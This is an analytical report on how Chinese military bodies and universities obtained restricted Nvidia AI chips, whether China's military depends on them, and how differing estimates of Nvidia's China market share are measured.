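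In November 2026, reporting moved from requests to purchases. Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from that year and reported that Northwestern Polytechnical's management school had bought two H200s in October from a local company, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology. AFP's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* reported that the university's cybersecurity school had bought two more in September.

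The university has been on the Entity List since 2001, and since 2019 US policy has been to refuse it licences in most circumstances. The January 2026 rule that eased H200 sales did not change that. The table lists purchases from 2026 for which the reports give both a price and a number of chips.

| University | Chips | Price (yuan) | Price per chip (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical, management school | 2 H200 | 874,700 | 437,350 |
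| Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school | 2 H200 | 796,000 | 398,000 |
| Shenzhen University | 3 H100 | 769,800 | 256,600 |
| Beihang University | 4 A800 | 489,000 | 122,250 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100 | 344,000 | 86,000 |

Of the buyers, only Northwestern Polytechnical and Beihang are among the Seven Sons. The other purchases suggest that Chinese universities in general could find restricted chips, and that defence-linked universities could buy from the same market.

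WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) reached a similar result for Tsinghua University, a leading Chinese research university, identifying 54 procurements of advanced AI hardware between November 2025 and May 2026. These included A100s, H100s and the new RTX 5090 gaming card. WireScreen stressed Tsinghua's ties to the defence establishment, but at almost eight orders a month, the university is probably equipping many civilian laboratories.

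Reuters wrote that the universities "bought" the chips, which is stronger than WireScreen's wording. It noted that Chinese law requires public procurement agencies to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner. This requirement makes delivery more likely, particularly for an order of two chips from a local dealer, but doesn't prove it.

The purpose is harder to establish. A management school is unlikely to be designing missiles. The university's cybersecurity school is a more worrying customer, because it has said publicly that many of its graduates go on to serve in military units.

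Restricted buyers also include state computing centres, which don't fit neatly into any of the three groups. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reported on 13 November that the national supercomputing centre in Jinan, in eastern China, was still obtaining Nvidia products.

### What changed after the controls

The clearest effect of the controls was delay. Costello told the Times that the Jiangnan Institute appeared to have more trouble obtaining chips after the 2022 and 2023 rules. Some of its tenders for American AI technology failed, and it had to reissue them in another form. He estimated that the military took about a year to adapt, by lowering its technical requirements and finding new channels. WireScreen also reported shortages among suppliers.

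Costello says the controls raised the cost of acquisition "at every stage". This is plausible, since a scarce chip that passes through more hands should cost more, but WireScreen's announcement doesn't include prices over time that would show how much more the PLA paid. The price of an H200 rose by 10% in the less than seven weeks between the two Northwestern Polytechnical purchases, but two orders from two schools are too few to establish a trend.

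Buyers also began to disguise their orders. WireScreen found that military units often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur. This would let an officer satisfy a preference for Chinese products while still getting the American chips the unit wanted. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a server's brand whose chips are in it.

The suppliers also became more varied. WireScreen mapped 374 firms, from large listed companies to one-employee shells that existed only to bid for a single blacklisted buyer. In one recurring pattern, a food-trading company suddenly became a distributor of graphics processors. CSET found that many PLA requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which may help explain the pattern, because an old company with a new name would meet that condition and a new company would not.

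PLA units were already ordering through resellers in 2020, before the controls, so the resellers could take on the extra work of finding restricted stock without the military having to change its habits much.

Renting is the more important change. In the January 2026 contracts that Reuters found, Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school paid 441,700 yuan to rent a server with eight H200s for seven months, and 441,000 yuan for a second one. In October the management school paid almost as much to buy a single H200. Renting costs about 7,900 yuan per chip per month, so buying an H200 would become cheaper only after more than four years of use, even ignoring the cost of electricity and the rest of the server.

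The school wanted the servers to adapt AI models and do reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. Another institute at the university rented at least 24 A100s for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations. Engineers run such simulations on aircraft and missiles, as well as bridges and pumps.

The PLA also rents computing time on chips it does not own. Its Joint Logistics Support Force, which supplies the other branches, awarded a 20-million-yuan contract for time on graphics processors to Paratera, a listed Chinese company that sells access to other firms' computers. A supplier to the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences charged 10 yuan per chip-hour for H800s in 2026. At that rate, the PLA's contract would pay for two million chip-hours, or about 230 chips running continuously for a year. That is more than twice the 97 chips that CSET counted in its entire 2020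 sample.

Customs officers cannot stop a rental, because no chips are shipped to the renter. The January 2026 rule requires screening of remote users, but only for chips exported under that rule. Northwestern Polytechnical signed its H200 rentals in the same month, so those chips probably reached the supplier some other way or were in a data centre abroad. Reuters found little information in the records about where the chips came from or where the servers were.

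The controls may also be making evidence of military demand scarcer. Northwestern Polytechnical's two purchase notices were no longer accessible on its website when AFP published its report in November, and the Times reported that the PLA was using channels that hid its role. A future study that finds fewer requests for Nvidia chips will have to establish whether the military is seeking fewer chips or publishing fewer of its requests.

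## How much of China's military power actually rests on US chips?

There is very little public evidence that Chinese weapons depend on US-designed AI chips. There is more evidence that the laboratories that design weapons do, and more still for AI models, which Chinese companies trained on Nvidia hardware and the PLA then adopted. A cut-off would hurt some of these more than others. A missile factory needs new chips for every missile it builds, but a laboratory can keep using the same computer for years, and others can copy a trained model without the chips used to train it.

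### Chips inside weapons

Taking a weapon apart is the surest way to learn what it contains, and analysts have done this with many Russian weapons. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025), from IISS, a London defence institute, reports that debris from Russian missiles and drones has consistently contained a significant proportion of foreign-made components, although 39 countries restrict sales to Russia. Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024) describes a ballistic missile that investigators examined in Kharkiv. It held more than 290 foreign electronic components, many with American brand names.

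No comparable public inventory of a Chinese weapon seems to exist. The best chance for one came in May 2025, when India recovered a largely intact PL-15E, a Chinese air-to-air missile that a Pakistani fighter had fired. India's defence research organisation is analysing it and adapting some of its features for an Indian missile, according to Army Recognition, a defence news site. Swarajya's *India Examining Wreckage of China's PL-15 Air-to-Air Missile Used by Pakistan* quotes the head of the Indian air force confirming that India was studying recovered wreckage. Defence Security Asia notes that public accounts of the missile are not based on officially released technical evaluations. India has good reason to keep its findings secret if it is copying the design.

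The closest thing to a parts list for Chinese military equipment comes from the surveillance balloon that the United States shot down in 2023. Straight Arrow News' *2023 Chinese spy balloon contained US tech* says that a US military analysis found components from companies including Iridium, which runs a satellite phone network, and the chipmakers Texas Instruments and Onsemi. The analysis isn't public. Fox News reported that Newsweek, which broke the story, relied on two people with direct knowledge of it. The parts seem to have been ordinary commercial ones, and nobody has reported finding an AI chip among them. The balloon was also not a weapon, so this is evidence that Chinese military engineers use American components when they are convenient.

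Most weapons don't need an advanced AI chip. A missile's guidance computer reads a few sensors, estimates the missile's position and adjusts its fins many times a second, which takes far less arithmetic than running a language model. Its chips also have to withstand heat and vibration and run on little power, and the manufacturer may need the same part for decades. Ukraine's military intelligence service examined Russia's Iskander-1000 ballistic missile and identified its most critical components as microprocessors, FPGAs (reprogrammable chips), memory and converters, which turn radio or sensor signals into numbers and back, according to TechRadar's *AMD FPGA and Micron memory found in Russia's Iskander-1000 ballistic missile*. Only five of the 43 parts in one flight-information unit were Russian.

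Chinese missiles presumably need the same kinds of parts, but China has a far larger chip industry than Russia. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, writes that Chinese companies are increasingly competitive in "mature-node" chips, which are made with older manufacturing processes. By 2021 SMIC was making chips at 14 nanometres, a more advanced process than the 28 nanometres used for the American Virtex-7 FPGA that a Chinese aerospace subsidiary ordered in 2020.

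Although China can manufacture at that level, it may not be able to design an equal to every specialised part. Its weapons would probably be most exposed in FPGAs and high-speed converters, which American companies have long dominated. One way of dealing with this is to copy the part, as with the Xilinx FPGA in the 2020 contracts.

The one well-documented case of an Nvidia chip in a weapons component involves a cheap chip. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* describes an experiment that researchers at the Beijing Power Machinery Research Institute and Dalian University of Technology published in March 2024. They put an Nvidia Jetson TX2i, a small module for industrial machines, into the controller of a scramjet, a type of engine that can power hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The controller has to adjust the fuel supply as the airflow changes, and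 the module cut the time for airflow calculations from seconds to 25 milliseconds.

The TX2i costs a few hundred dollars, has about one-fiftieth of the H100's peak performance and is not under US export control. The researchers ruled out high-performance graphics cards because they were too heavy and used too much power. They wrote that a real vehicle would need further modelling of its air inlet and shock waves. The newspaper could not establish why the researchers had chosen an Nvidia product and noted that hypersonic weapons can run on different types of chip. The experiment is weak evidence that Chinese missiles contain Nvidia chips, let alone that they need them.

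Isaac Harris, whose Frontier Security Institute advises national security officials on AI, told Bloomberg of data-centre chips, "Nobody is talking about putting a GPU into a weapons system." Small modules in drones and robots are an exception. A PLA unit asked for a Jetson module for a 33-pound robot dog but later withdrew the request, according to Neowin, a technology news site summarising a Business Insider investigation.

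### The computers that design weapons

The Washington Post reported in 2021 that the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, a secretive facility run by a PLA major general, was using a supercomputer to simulate hypersonic flight with the help of American technology. The facility has been on the Entity List since 1999. The article, which the University of Colorado Boulder (2021) republished, is not evidence about US-designed chips, though it can easily be mistaken for it. Designing a hypersonic missile requires analysing hundreds or thousands of combinations of heat, lift and drag, which Iain Boyd, who directs a national security centre at the university, told the Post could take a decade without supercomputers.

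The processors in this supercomputer came from Phytium, a Chinese company with close links to the PLA. This report counts them as domestic chips, and they were general-purpose processors rather than AI chips. The American contribution was in how they were made. Phytium was a customer of Cadence, the American company that had also sold chip-design tools to NUDT, and of its American rival Synopsys. TSMC manufactured the chips in Taiwan. Another Taiwanese company, Alchip, handled the last stage of the design and said Phytium had signed an agreement that the chips were not for military use.

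The evidence linking the chips to missiles comes mainly from former officials and analysts, many of whom the Post did not name. The centre's scientists wrote in papers from 2018 and 2019 that they had used Phytium chips for their calculations, but those papers do not discuss hypersonic weapons.

The United States put Phytium on the Entity List in April 2021, just after the Post broke the story. According to The China Project's *Alibaba's silicon chip in the age of hypersonic missiles*, TSMC then stopped making the company's chips, although the foreign direct product rule did not formally require it to. China therefore depended on a factory in Taiwan for these processors, and Washington could exploit that dependence. Phytium survived in some form, since NUDT was still specifying its processors for a server in April 2026.

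A similar change had already taken place in nuclear research. China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer used Intel processors, and The Register's *China shops around US bans to power its nuclear weapons research program* (2023) reports that the United States blacklisted its host centre in 2015 after learning that the machine had served "nuclear activities". Its planned successor, Tianhe-3, was to use Phytium's chips, according to Chinese state media. Chinese state bodies had founded Phytium in August 2014, so the ban probably sped up a replacement that China already wanted. This is some of the best evidence that Chinese military laboratories can do without American processors, at least for this kind of computing, although a foreign factory made the substitutes for years.

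The clearest case of a weapons laboratory using US-designed chips is the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons and has been on the Entity List since 1997. *China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban* (Lin and Strumpf, 2023), a Wall Street Journal review of the academy's procurement documents, found that it had obtained American chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years, mostly through small Chinese companies. In a November 2020 tender, the academy asked for computing systems with 60 Intel processors and 49 Nvidia chips, including four V100s, which were powerful data-centre chips at the time.

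Lin and Strumpf also found 34 of the academy's research papers from the previous decade that mentioned American semiconductors. Nuclear experts judged that at least seven could be relevant to maintaining a nuclear stockpile. Six concerned inertial confinement fusion, in which powerful lasers compress fuel until its atoms fuse. Countries that no longer test nuclear weapons use such experiments to check and refine the computer codes that predict how a warhead will behave.

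Some of the hardware in these papers was surprisingly modest. One of the six used an Intel Core i7-7800X processor and an Nvidia GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, which would suit a good gaming PC. Buyers could find versions of the academy's Intel and Nvidia chips on Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace. The Register points out that the GTX 1080 Ti uses the same silicon as Nvidia's Tesla P40 data-centre chip, so a laboratory could get much of the same performance from a consumer card. An embargo on a nuclear laboratory is almost unenforceable for goods this easy to buy. The papers also don't show that the laboratory depends on these chips, because researchers who can do their work on a gaming card have many alternatives.

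The New York Times reports that the records WireScreen collected later also include requests from units that work on nuclear explosive simulations. That suggests continuing demand from the nuclear complex, but the newspaper does not say how many chips these units wanted or whether they received them.

American software may matter more than American chips in missile design. In October 2022 the Post reported more than 300 sales of American technology since 2019 to organisations involved in hypersonics or missiles. The products it named were mostly engineering software, such as programs that simulate how an aircraft's structure bends in fast-moving air, along with instruments for measuring flow in wind tunnels. None of them was a chip. At least 50 of the buyers were on the Entity List.

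A scientist at a university laboratory that tests hypersonic vehicles told the Post that "we can't do certain things without foreign technology". Chip procurement records contain no such direct testimony of dependence. But software is much harder to withhold than hardware. A second scientist said that research institutes easily shared programs, and the American company Ansys suggested that its software might have reached military users through piracy. The Post could not determine whether any of the programs had helped to design the hypersonic missile that China tested in 2021.

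### How strongly the PLA favours Chinese parts

The New York Times reports that China has regulations encouraging its military to use domestic technology, but does not say how strict they are. McFaul and Bresnick found that many of the PLA's AI-related tenders required domestic technology, yet hundreds of tenders asked for American hardware. Either the rules allow exceptions or units can get around them, for example by ordering Nvidia chips inside a server from an approved Chinese brand.

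China also has a wider programme, known as *xinchuang*, to replace foreign information technology with domestic products. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation study, describes one company that has benefited, Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private firm with clearance for classified work. The firm advertises its domestically produced core components, and its computers mainly use Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. It has won contracts for AI hardware worth tens of millions of yuan from the PLA and other defence organisations, including the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation. In 2020 a subsidiary of the same group ordered Nvidia and Xilinx chips.

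Sunny Cheung, who analysed several hundred tenders from six months of 2025, told Reuters that the PLA was making more use of contractors that claim to use only domestic hardware (Taipei Times, 2025). Reuters found demand for Huawei chips among PLA affiliates but could not confirm the trend. Contractors also use that claim to sell their products, and neither Cheung nor Reuters reports that anyone opened the machines to check.

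Patents offer a further check by indicating which chips researchers use. Over about two years, Reuters identified 35 applications by academics at NUDT and the Seven Sons that mentioned using Nvidia's A100. The same institutions filed 15 AI-related patents that cited Huawei Ascend hardware. Nvidia was well ahead, especially since Reuters counted only one of its models, but 15 patents is a sizeable number for chips that appeared in none of CSET's 24 contracts from 2020.

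The patents probably lag behind current purchases, because a researcher who bought an A100 legally in 2021 could still be using it in 2025. Reuters could not tell when the chips had left the United States. In June 2025 the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering filed a patent for a system, trained on A100s, that detects targets in satellite or aerial images. The Rocket Force operates China's land-based missiles, so this is a fairly direct military use, but the patent doesn't show that anyone built the finished system.

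In a rare admission from a serving officer, Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at NUDT, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

### Chinese models trained on American chips

The PLA can also benefit from American chips that it never uses itself, such as those that trained DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek published the trained parameters, so any contractor can download, adapt and install them on a military network. Such a system can run on Huawei chips even though its model was trained on Nvidia hardware.

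There is good evidence that PLA units want these systems. Reuters saw a dozen tenders from PLA entities in 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek's models, and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. Cheung and Lau found dozens of procurement documents in six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools, though they acknowledge that military AI notices are a small share of those on the procurement platform.

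McFaul and Bresnick describe several of these requests. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a range for training cyber troops, with DeepSeek or similar models providing "intelligent attack" functions. Another unit asked for a command-and-control system for groups of uncrewed vehicles, and a third wanted a DeepSeek model for propaganda and "psychological attack". The state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle powered by DeepSeek, in February 2025. It can carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour, according to the Taipei Times.

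It is harder to judge how much these systems add to China's military power. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. That would give the humans about 17 seconds per scenario, so the comparison can't be with serious human planning. Reuters could not verify the claim.

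Cheung and Lau cite experts at the PLA's own Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy who consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous platforms and found that its V3 model's choice of targets was sometimes unstable or over-aggressive. Other evaluations reported uneven response times and tests too small to support firm conclusions. AI of every kind is also a small part of the PLA's publicly disclosed spending. CSET found that the 2,090 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024 that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military.

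McFaul and Bresnick nevertheless consider this route important because civilian companies, rather than the government, build China's most capable models, and the PLA adopts them. Anything that slows those companies should therefore eventually slow the military too. This reasoning is sound for future models, but a cut in the supply of chips would not take away a model that the PLA has already installed. PLA researchers also value DeepSeek partly because it needs less computing power and can run on Huawei's processors.

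The argument also assumes that Chinese companies can't train comparable models on Chinese chips. Bresnick mentions that the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI has released a model trained on domestic chips, but he expects leading companies to keep training on American ones in the short term. If he is right, the PLA's use of models trained on US-designed chips is its most substantial dependence on those chips. It is also the hardest to measure, because nobody knows how much worse the PLA's tools would be if DeepSeek had trained its models on other chips.

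### Testing Nvidia's reply

Nvidia denies that the Chinese military relies on its products. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it would be "silly" to think the military would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", and that China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the military had requested. He also told Reuters that using restricted products for military purposes would be a "nonstarter" without support, software or maintenance.

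The nuclear weapons academy sought 49 Nvidia chips in a single tender, so "a few dozen" understates what military buyers have asked for. "Second-hand" doesn't fit all the requests either, because some PLA buyers wanted H100s in their original packaging, with installation on site, according to Neowin. Those terms suggest that Chinese contractors can provide some of the support that Nvidia withholds. In *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*, Thubron mentions a surge in Chinese businesses that repair advanced Nvidia chips.

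Nvidia's claim about scale is better supported. The research firm IDC estimates that roughly 4 million AI chips were shipped in China in 2025, about 41,000 for every one of the 97 chips CSET identified from 2020. WireScreen's announcement gives no total number of chips for its 540 or so records. If each record stood for one server with eight chips, the total over seven years would be about 4,300, or 0.1% of the chips shipped in 2025 alone. Even at 100 chips per record, it would be 54,000, or about 1.4%.

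These rough estimates leave out secret purchases and include requests that suppliers may never have filled. Secret purchases would have to be many times larger than the visible ones for the PLA to be a major customer in the Chinese market.

China's own production could cover needs of that size. Bresnick cites a forecast that Huawei will make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, more than 170 times the 4,300 chips in the estimate above. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Huawei to make millions of chips in all, according to The New York Times. But it would be misleading to call the rest spare, because Chinese AI companies want those chips too. Bresnick calculates that Huawei's 750,000 will provide less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce.

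Ryan Fedasiuk, now at the American Enterprise Institute, told Bloomberg that the PLA has no realistic choice but to depend on Nvidia, because Nvidia's chips are better and there are too few Huawei alternatives to bid on. 100 Trust's contracts show that some military buyers do have a choice. His argument is more convincing for a laboratory that needs a supplier within a few months than for the PLA as a whole, which Beijing could presumably give priority for domestic chips. The documented demand looks like a preference for faster, more familiar chips, which Chinese ones could replace with some loss of speed and some extra effort.

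Nvidia's comparison with 100,000-chip systems is less helpful. Companies need enormous clusters to train leading models or serve millions of customers, and hardly any of the documented military requests involve either. The table shows how little hardware some of the known tasks use.

| Task | Who used or requested it | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a scramjet engine | Research institute and university, 2024 | 1 Jetson TX2i |
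| Research on laser fusion | Nuclear weapons academy | 1 gaming card |
| Supporting decisions with DeepSeek | PLA buyer | 4 RTX 6000 |
| Running the full DeepSeek-R1 model | PLA buyers, three requests | At least 8 H20 each |
| Modelling radar and infrared signatures | PLA laboratory, May 2025 | 16 H100 |
| Running advanced AI systems | Commercial companies, by Nvidia's account | 100,000 or more |

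The request for eight H20s reflects the size of the model. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. Eight H20s have 96 gigabytes each, or 768 in total, which leaves enough memory for a modest number of people to use the model at once. Training a program to recognise ships or aircraft in images can take even less hardware, and Bresnick notes that several military uses of computer vision don't necessarily require advanced chips. He says the tasks that do require them include combining data from many sensors, running and training language models, and supporting commanders' decisions.

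Even if the PLA gave a thousand units an eight-chip server each, they would need only 8,000 chips, or 0.2% of the number shipped in China in 2025. Continuous analysis of video from many satellites and drones would need far more. A military would probably classify such a system, and the public records do not show whether the PLA has one or whose chips it uses.

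## How large is Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market, and how is it measured?

Nvidia supplied about a third of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, down from 55% in 2025, according to the research firm IDC. The brokerage Bernstein had forecast 8% for 2026, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share was already zero. The often-quoted 95% share dates from around 2022, before the United States restricted AI chips by performance.

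Some of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different dates, and the market changed a great deal in those four years. The rest comes from what analysts measure. They can count chips (unit share), the money spent on them (revenue share) or the computing power they provide (compute share), and can include or leave out gaming cards, Huawei's chips and smuggled goods. News reports often give a percentage without explaining these choices.

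### Where the 95% figure comes from

Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022), a history of the semiconductor industry, brought to many readers an unnamed Chinese study's estimate that Nvidia designed "as many as 95 percent" of the GPUs in Chinese servers running AI. Energy Skeptic's *Book review of “Chip War” and the Fragility of microchips* reproduces Miller's sentence.

That claim is narrower than it sounds. "As many as" suggests the figure is the top of a range. The study counted only GPUs, which excludes Huawei's Ascend chips and other ASICs. The figure also seems to describe the chips data centres already had, which may differ from what they were buying that year.

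Fubon Securities, a Taiwanese brokerage, estimated that Nvidia had nearly 95% of the market for accelerators that train AI in large data centres. Bloomberg reported the estimate on 2 September 2022, just after the US government told Nvidia to stop selling its A100 to Chinese customers. According to the article, which the South African news site TechCentral republished, AMD had the rest of the market. The context suggests that this market is China's, but the article doesn't say so outright.

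If AMD had the rest of the market, Chinese suppliers had none of it, but the same article describes Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, as a home-grown alternative to Nvidia and quotes an analyst who mentions Alibaba's data-centre GPUs. Fubon either ignored Chinese sales because they were so small or measured a category of high-end chips that excluded them.

Six months later, Chen (2023) used the number differently in *The AI Lockout*, citing Fubon for the claim that 95% of China's large data centres ran on Nvidia chips. A data centre that runs on Nvidia chips can contain other chips too, so this claim could be true even if Nvidia's share of the chips was well below 95%.

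Huang repeated the 95% figure for years but dated it in different ways. *US export curbs on AI chips to China 'a failure'* (Vaid, 2025) reports him saying that Nvidia's share had fallen from nearly 95% at the start of Joe Biden's presidency, in January 2021, to 50%. In a 2026 Associated Press interview, which appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia’s AI chip sales in China stall*, he said Nvidia had about 95% "before the export control", which could mean any time up to autumn 2022.

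Huang doesn't seem to have given a unit or a method on either occasion. Nvidia knows its own sales but has to estimate its competitors'. He also had a reason to prefer a high starting figure, because he was citing the fall as an argument against export controls.

Other evidence also shows that Nvidia dominated AI computing in China around 2022. Nvidia warned that year that new restrictions might cost it $400 million in sales in one quarter, while AMD expected no "material impact" on its business. Chen also cites an American study that found most Chinese large language models were trained on Nvidia chips. But the 95% figure applies to GPUs, or at most to high-end accelerators, so Nvidia's share of all AI chips must have been lower.

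### The estimates since 2024

IDC measures market share by the number of units shipped. Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million of the roughly 4 million AI accelerator cards that reached the Chinese market in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). Huawei shipped 812,000, or about 20%, and AMD shipped 160,000. Chinese companies together had 41% of the market. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 of 2.008 million cards and Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28%, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

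Bernstein's estimates of Nvidia's share are lower. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (December 2025) reported that Bernstein put the share at 66% in 2024 and about 54% in 2025. Bernstein expected Huawei to have about half of the market and AMD about 12% in 2026, which would put AMD ahead of Nvidia. Bernstein later lowered its estimate of Nvidia's 2025 share to about 40%, roughly level with Huawei.

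The market research firm TrendForce estimates Chinese suppliers' share rather than Nvidia's. On 9 December 2025, the day after Trump's H200 announcement, TrendForce's *China’s CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025) forecast that domestic chips would take 50% of the market in 2026. By August 2026 the firm expected nearly 90%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. That would leave about 10% for all foreign companies.

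| Period | Nvidia's share | Whose figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 or earlier | Up to 95% | A Chinese study cited by Miller | GPUs in Chinese AI servers |
| September 2022 | Nearly 95% | Fubon, in TechCentral | Data-centre AI accelerators, with none from Chinese companies |
| 2024 | 66% | Bernstein, in TMTPost | Not stated |
| May 2025 | 50% | Huang, in Vaid | Not stated |
| October 2025 | Zero | Huang | Not stated, but apparently Nvidia's current sales |
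| 2025 | 55% | IDC, in Khaleej Times | Cards shipped: 2.2 million of about 4 million |
| 2025 | About 54%, later about 40% | Bernstein, in TMTPost and the Los Angeles Times | Not stated |
| First half of 2026 | 34% | IDC, in The Standard | Accelerators shipped: 678,000 of 2.008 million |
| 2026, forecast | 8% | Bernstein, in TMTPost | Not stated |
| 2026, forecast | About 10% for all foreign suppliers | TrendForce, in Tom's Hardware | High-end AI chips |

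IDC and Bernstein disagree most about Huawei. IDC counts 2.7 Nvidia chips shipped in 2025 for every Huawei chip, but Bernstein gives the two companies equal shares. They could both be right if Bernstein measured revenue and the average Huawei chip sold for about 2.7 times as much as the average Nvidia chip. That is possible if Nvidia shipped many cheap cards.

The forecasts for 2026 are harder to reconcile with IDC's figures. IDC expects total shipments to grow by 19% this year, to about 4.8 million. Bernstein's forecast of an 8% share for Nvidia would then be about 380,000 chips, but by IDC's count Nvidia had shipped far more than that by the end of June. Even if it shipped nothing in the second half, its share for the year would be about 14%. Unless Bernstein was wrong, it was probably not counting the same chips as IDC.

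### Breaking 2025 into halves

The figures for 2026 also make it possible to work out when Nvidia's share fell. IDC says that Nvidia's shipments in the first half of 2026 were down 44% from a year earlier, so 678,000 is 56% of the earlier number:

678,000 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.21 million in the first half of 2025

2.2 million − 1.21 million ≈ 990,000 in the second half of 2025

Because the published numbers are rounded, the second result could be off by about 60,000 either way.

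The same method gives the size of the whole market in the first half of 2025. IDC reports that GPU shipments fell 26% to 991,000 in the first half of 2026, which implies about 1.34 million a year earlier. Shipments of other accelerators rose nearly 80% to 1.016 million, from about 565,000. The total for the first half of 2025 was therefore about 1.9 million, and Nvidia had roughly 64% of it. Its share fell to about 47% in the second half, so the 55% figure for 2025 averages two quite different half-years. In the first half of 2026, its share was 34%.

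This breakdown also shows how much the 95% figure depends on counting only GPUs. Nvidia had about 90% of the GPUs shipped in the first half of 2025, which isn't far below the estimates from 2022. In the first half of 2026 it still had about 68% of GPUs but only 34% of all accelerators, so people could quote the same IDC report to show either that Nvidia still dominated the Chinese market or that it had declined.

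IDC expects GPU shipments to fall by only 9% in 2026 as a whole, so it must expect a much stronger second half. Its report came out before Nvidia announced in November that it would stop shipping its licensed Hopper products to China, according to the Hindustan Times' *'We've got this'*. Hopper is the chip family that includes the H100, H200 and H20. The forecast could still prove right without Nvidia, because Chinese companies also make GPUs.

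### Did Nvidia's share really fall to zero?

SlashGear's *Nvidia's Market Share Plummeted In China* quotes Huang as saying in an October 2025 interview, "At the moment, we are 100% out of China." He said Nvidia's share there had fallen from 95% to zero. By IDC's count, though, Nvidia shipped nearly a million chips in China in the second half of 2025.

Nvidia's reported sales come close to supporting Jensen Huang's claim that its market share in China has fallen to zero. The company told US regulators that it made no H20 sales to customers based in China in its second fiscal quarter, which ended in late July 2025, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's China market share fallen to zero*. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said H20 sales were about $50 million in the next quarter, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Computer Weekly's *Nvidia prepares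 for exponential growth in AI inference* gives Nvidia's total data-centre revenue for that quarter as $51 billion, so the H20 brought in about 0.1% of it.

The large Chinese H20 orders of spring 2025 work out to a little over $12,000 per chip. At that price, $50 million would buy about 4,000 chips. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped nearly 250 times that number in the second half of 2025.

IDC's total for the year, 2.2 million cards, also looks odd. At $12,000 each, they would have cost more than $26 billion, but Nvidia's revenue from all products in China was $17 billion in its previous fiscal year. Because of the April 2025 halt, Nvidia is unlikely to have sold that many H20s directly to Chinese customers. Many of the cards must have been cheaper than an H20 or reached China by some other route.

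Tom's Hardware says that Nvidia did not officially ship any new accelerators to Chinese customers in the first half of 2026. Huang told shareholders that the H200 had "yet to generate any revenue" in China. Nvidia's sales forecast for May to July left out data-centre compute revenue from China, and the company said the same of its latest outlook in November, according to The National's *Nvidia posts strong outlook* (2026).

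A forecast that assumes no revenue is weaker evidence than financial accounts that show none, because a cautious company may leave out sales it can't be sure of. Nvidia may also have shipped some Hopper products after June, since it said in November that it would "no longer" ship them. But 678,000 H20s would have brought in about $8 billion, which Nvidia could hardly have overlooked.

IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted, or whether its total included smuggled chips such as the banned B200.

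One possible explanation is timing. IDC may count a chip when a server containing it reaches the customer, while Nvidia records the sale when it supplies a distributor or server maker. H20s sold before the April 2025 halt could therefore appear in IDC's figures months later. This could explain part of the discrepancy in the second half of 2025, but it is less convincing for 2026, nine to fourteen months after the halt.

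Another possibility is that IDC counts cheaper cards. Nvidia's forecasts leave out only data-centre compute revenue from China, and the company reports gaming cards separately. Chinese buyers do use gaming cards for AI. Jeff Pu, an analyst at Haitong International Securities, said in 2022 that large Chinese data-centre customers were buying Nvidia's gaming cards as substitutes, although they had to modify them heavily. Tsinghua University was still ordering gaming cards in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates Nvidia's shipments from its revenue and prices, acknowledges that some AI developers use gaming cards but leaves them out, so its totals could be very different from those of an analyst who includes them.

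Smuggling is the third. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought over $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July, and a US indictment accusing employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Shenzhen University paid the equivalent of about $36,000 for each H100 it bought in 2026. At that price, the two cases would total fewer than 100,000 chips, about a seventh of IDC's 678,000, even if all had arrived in the same six months. Undetected smuggling could add many more, but it would have to be several times larger than these known cases to fill the gap.

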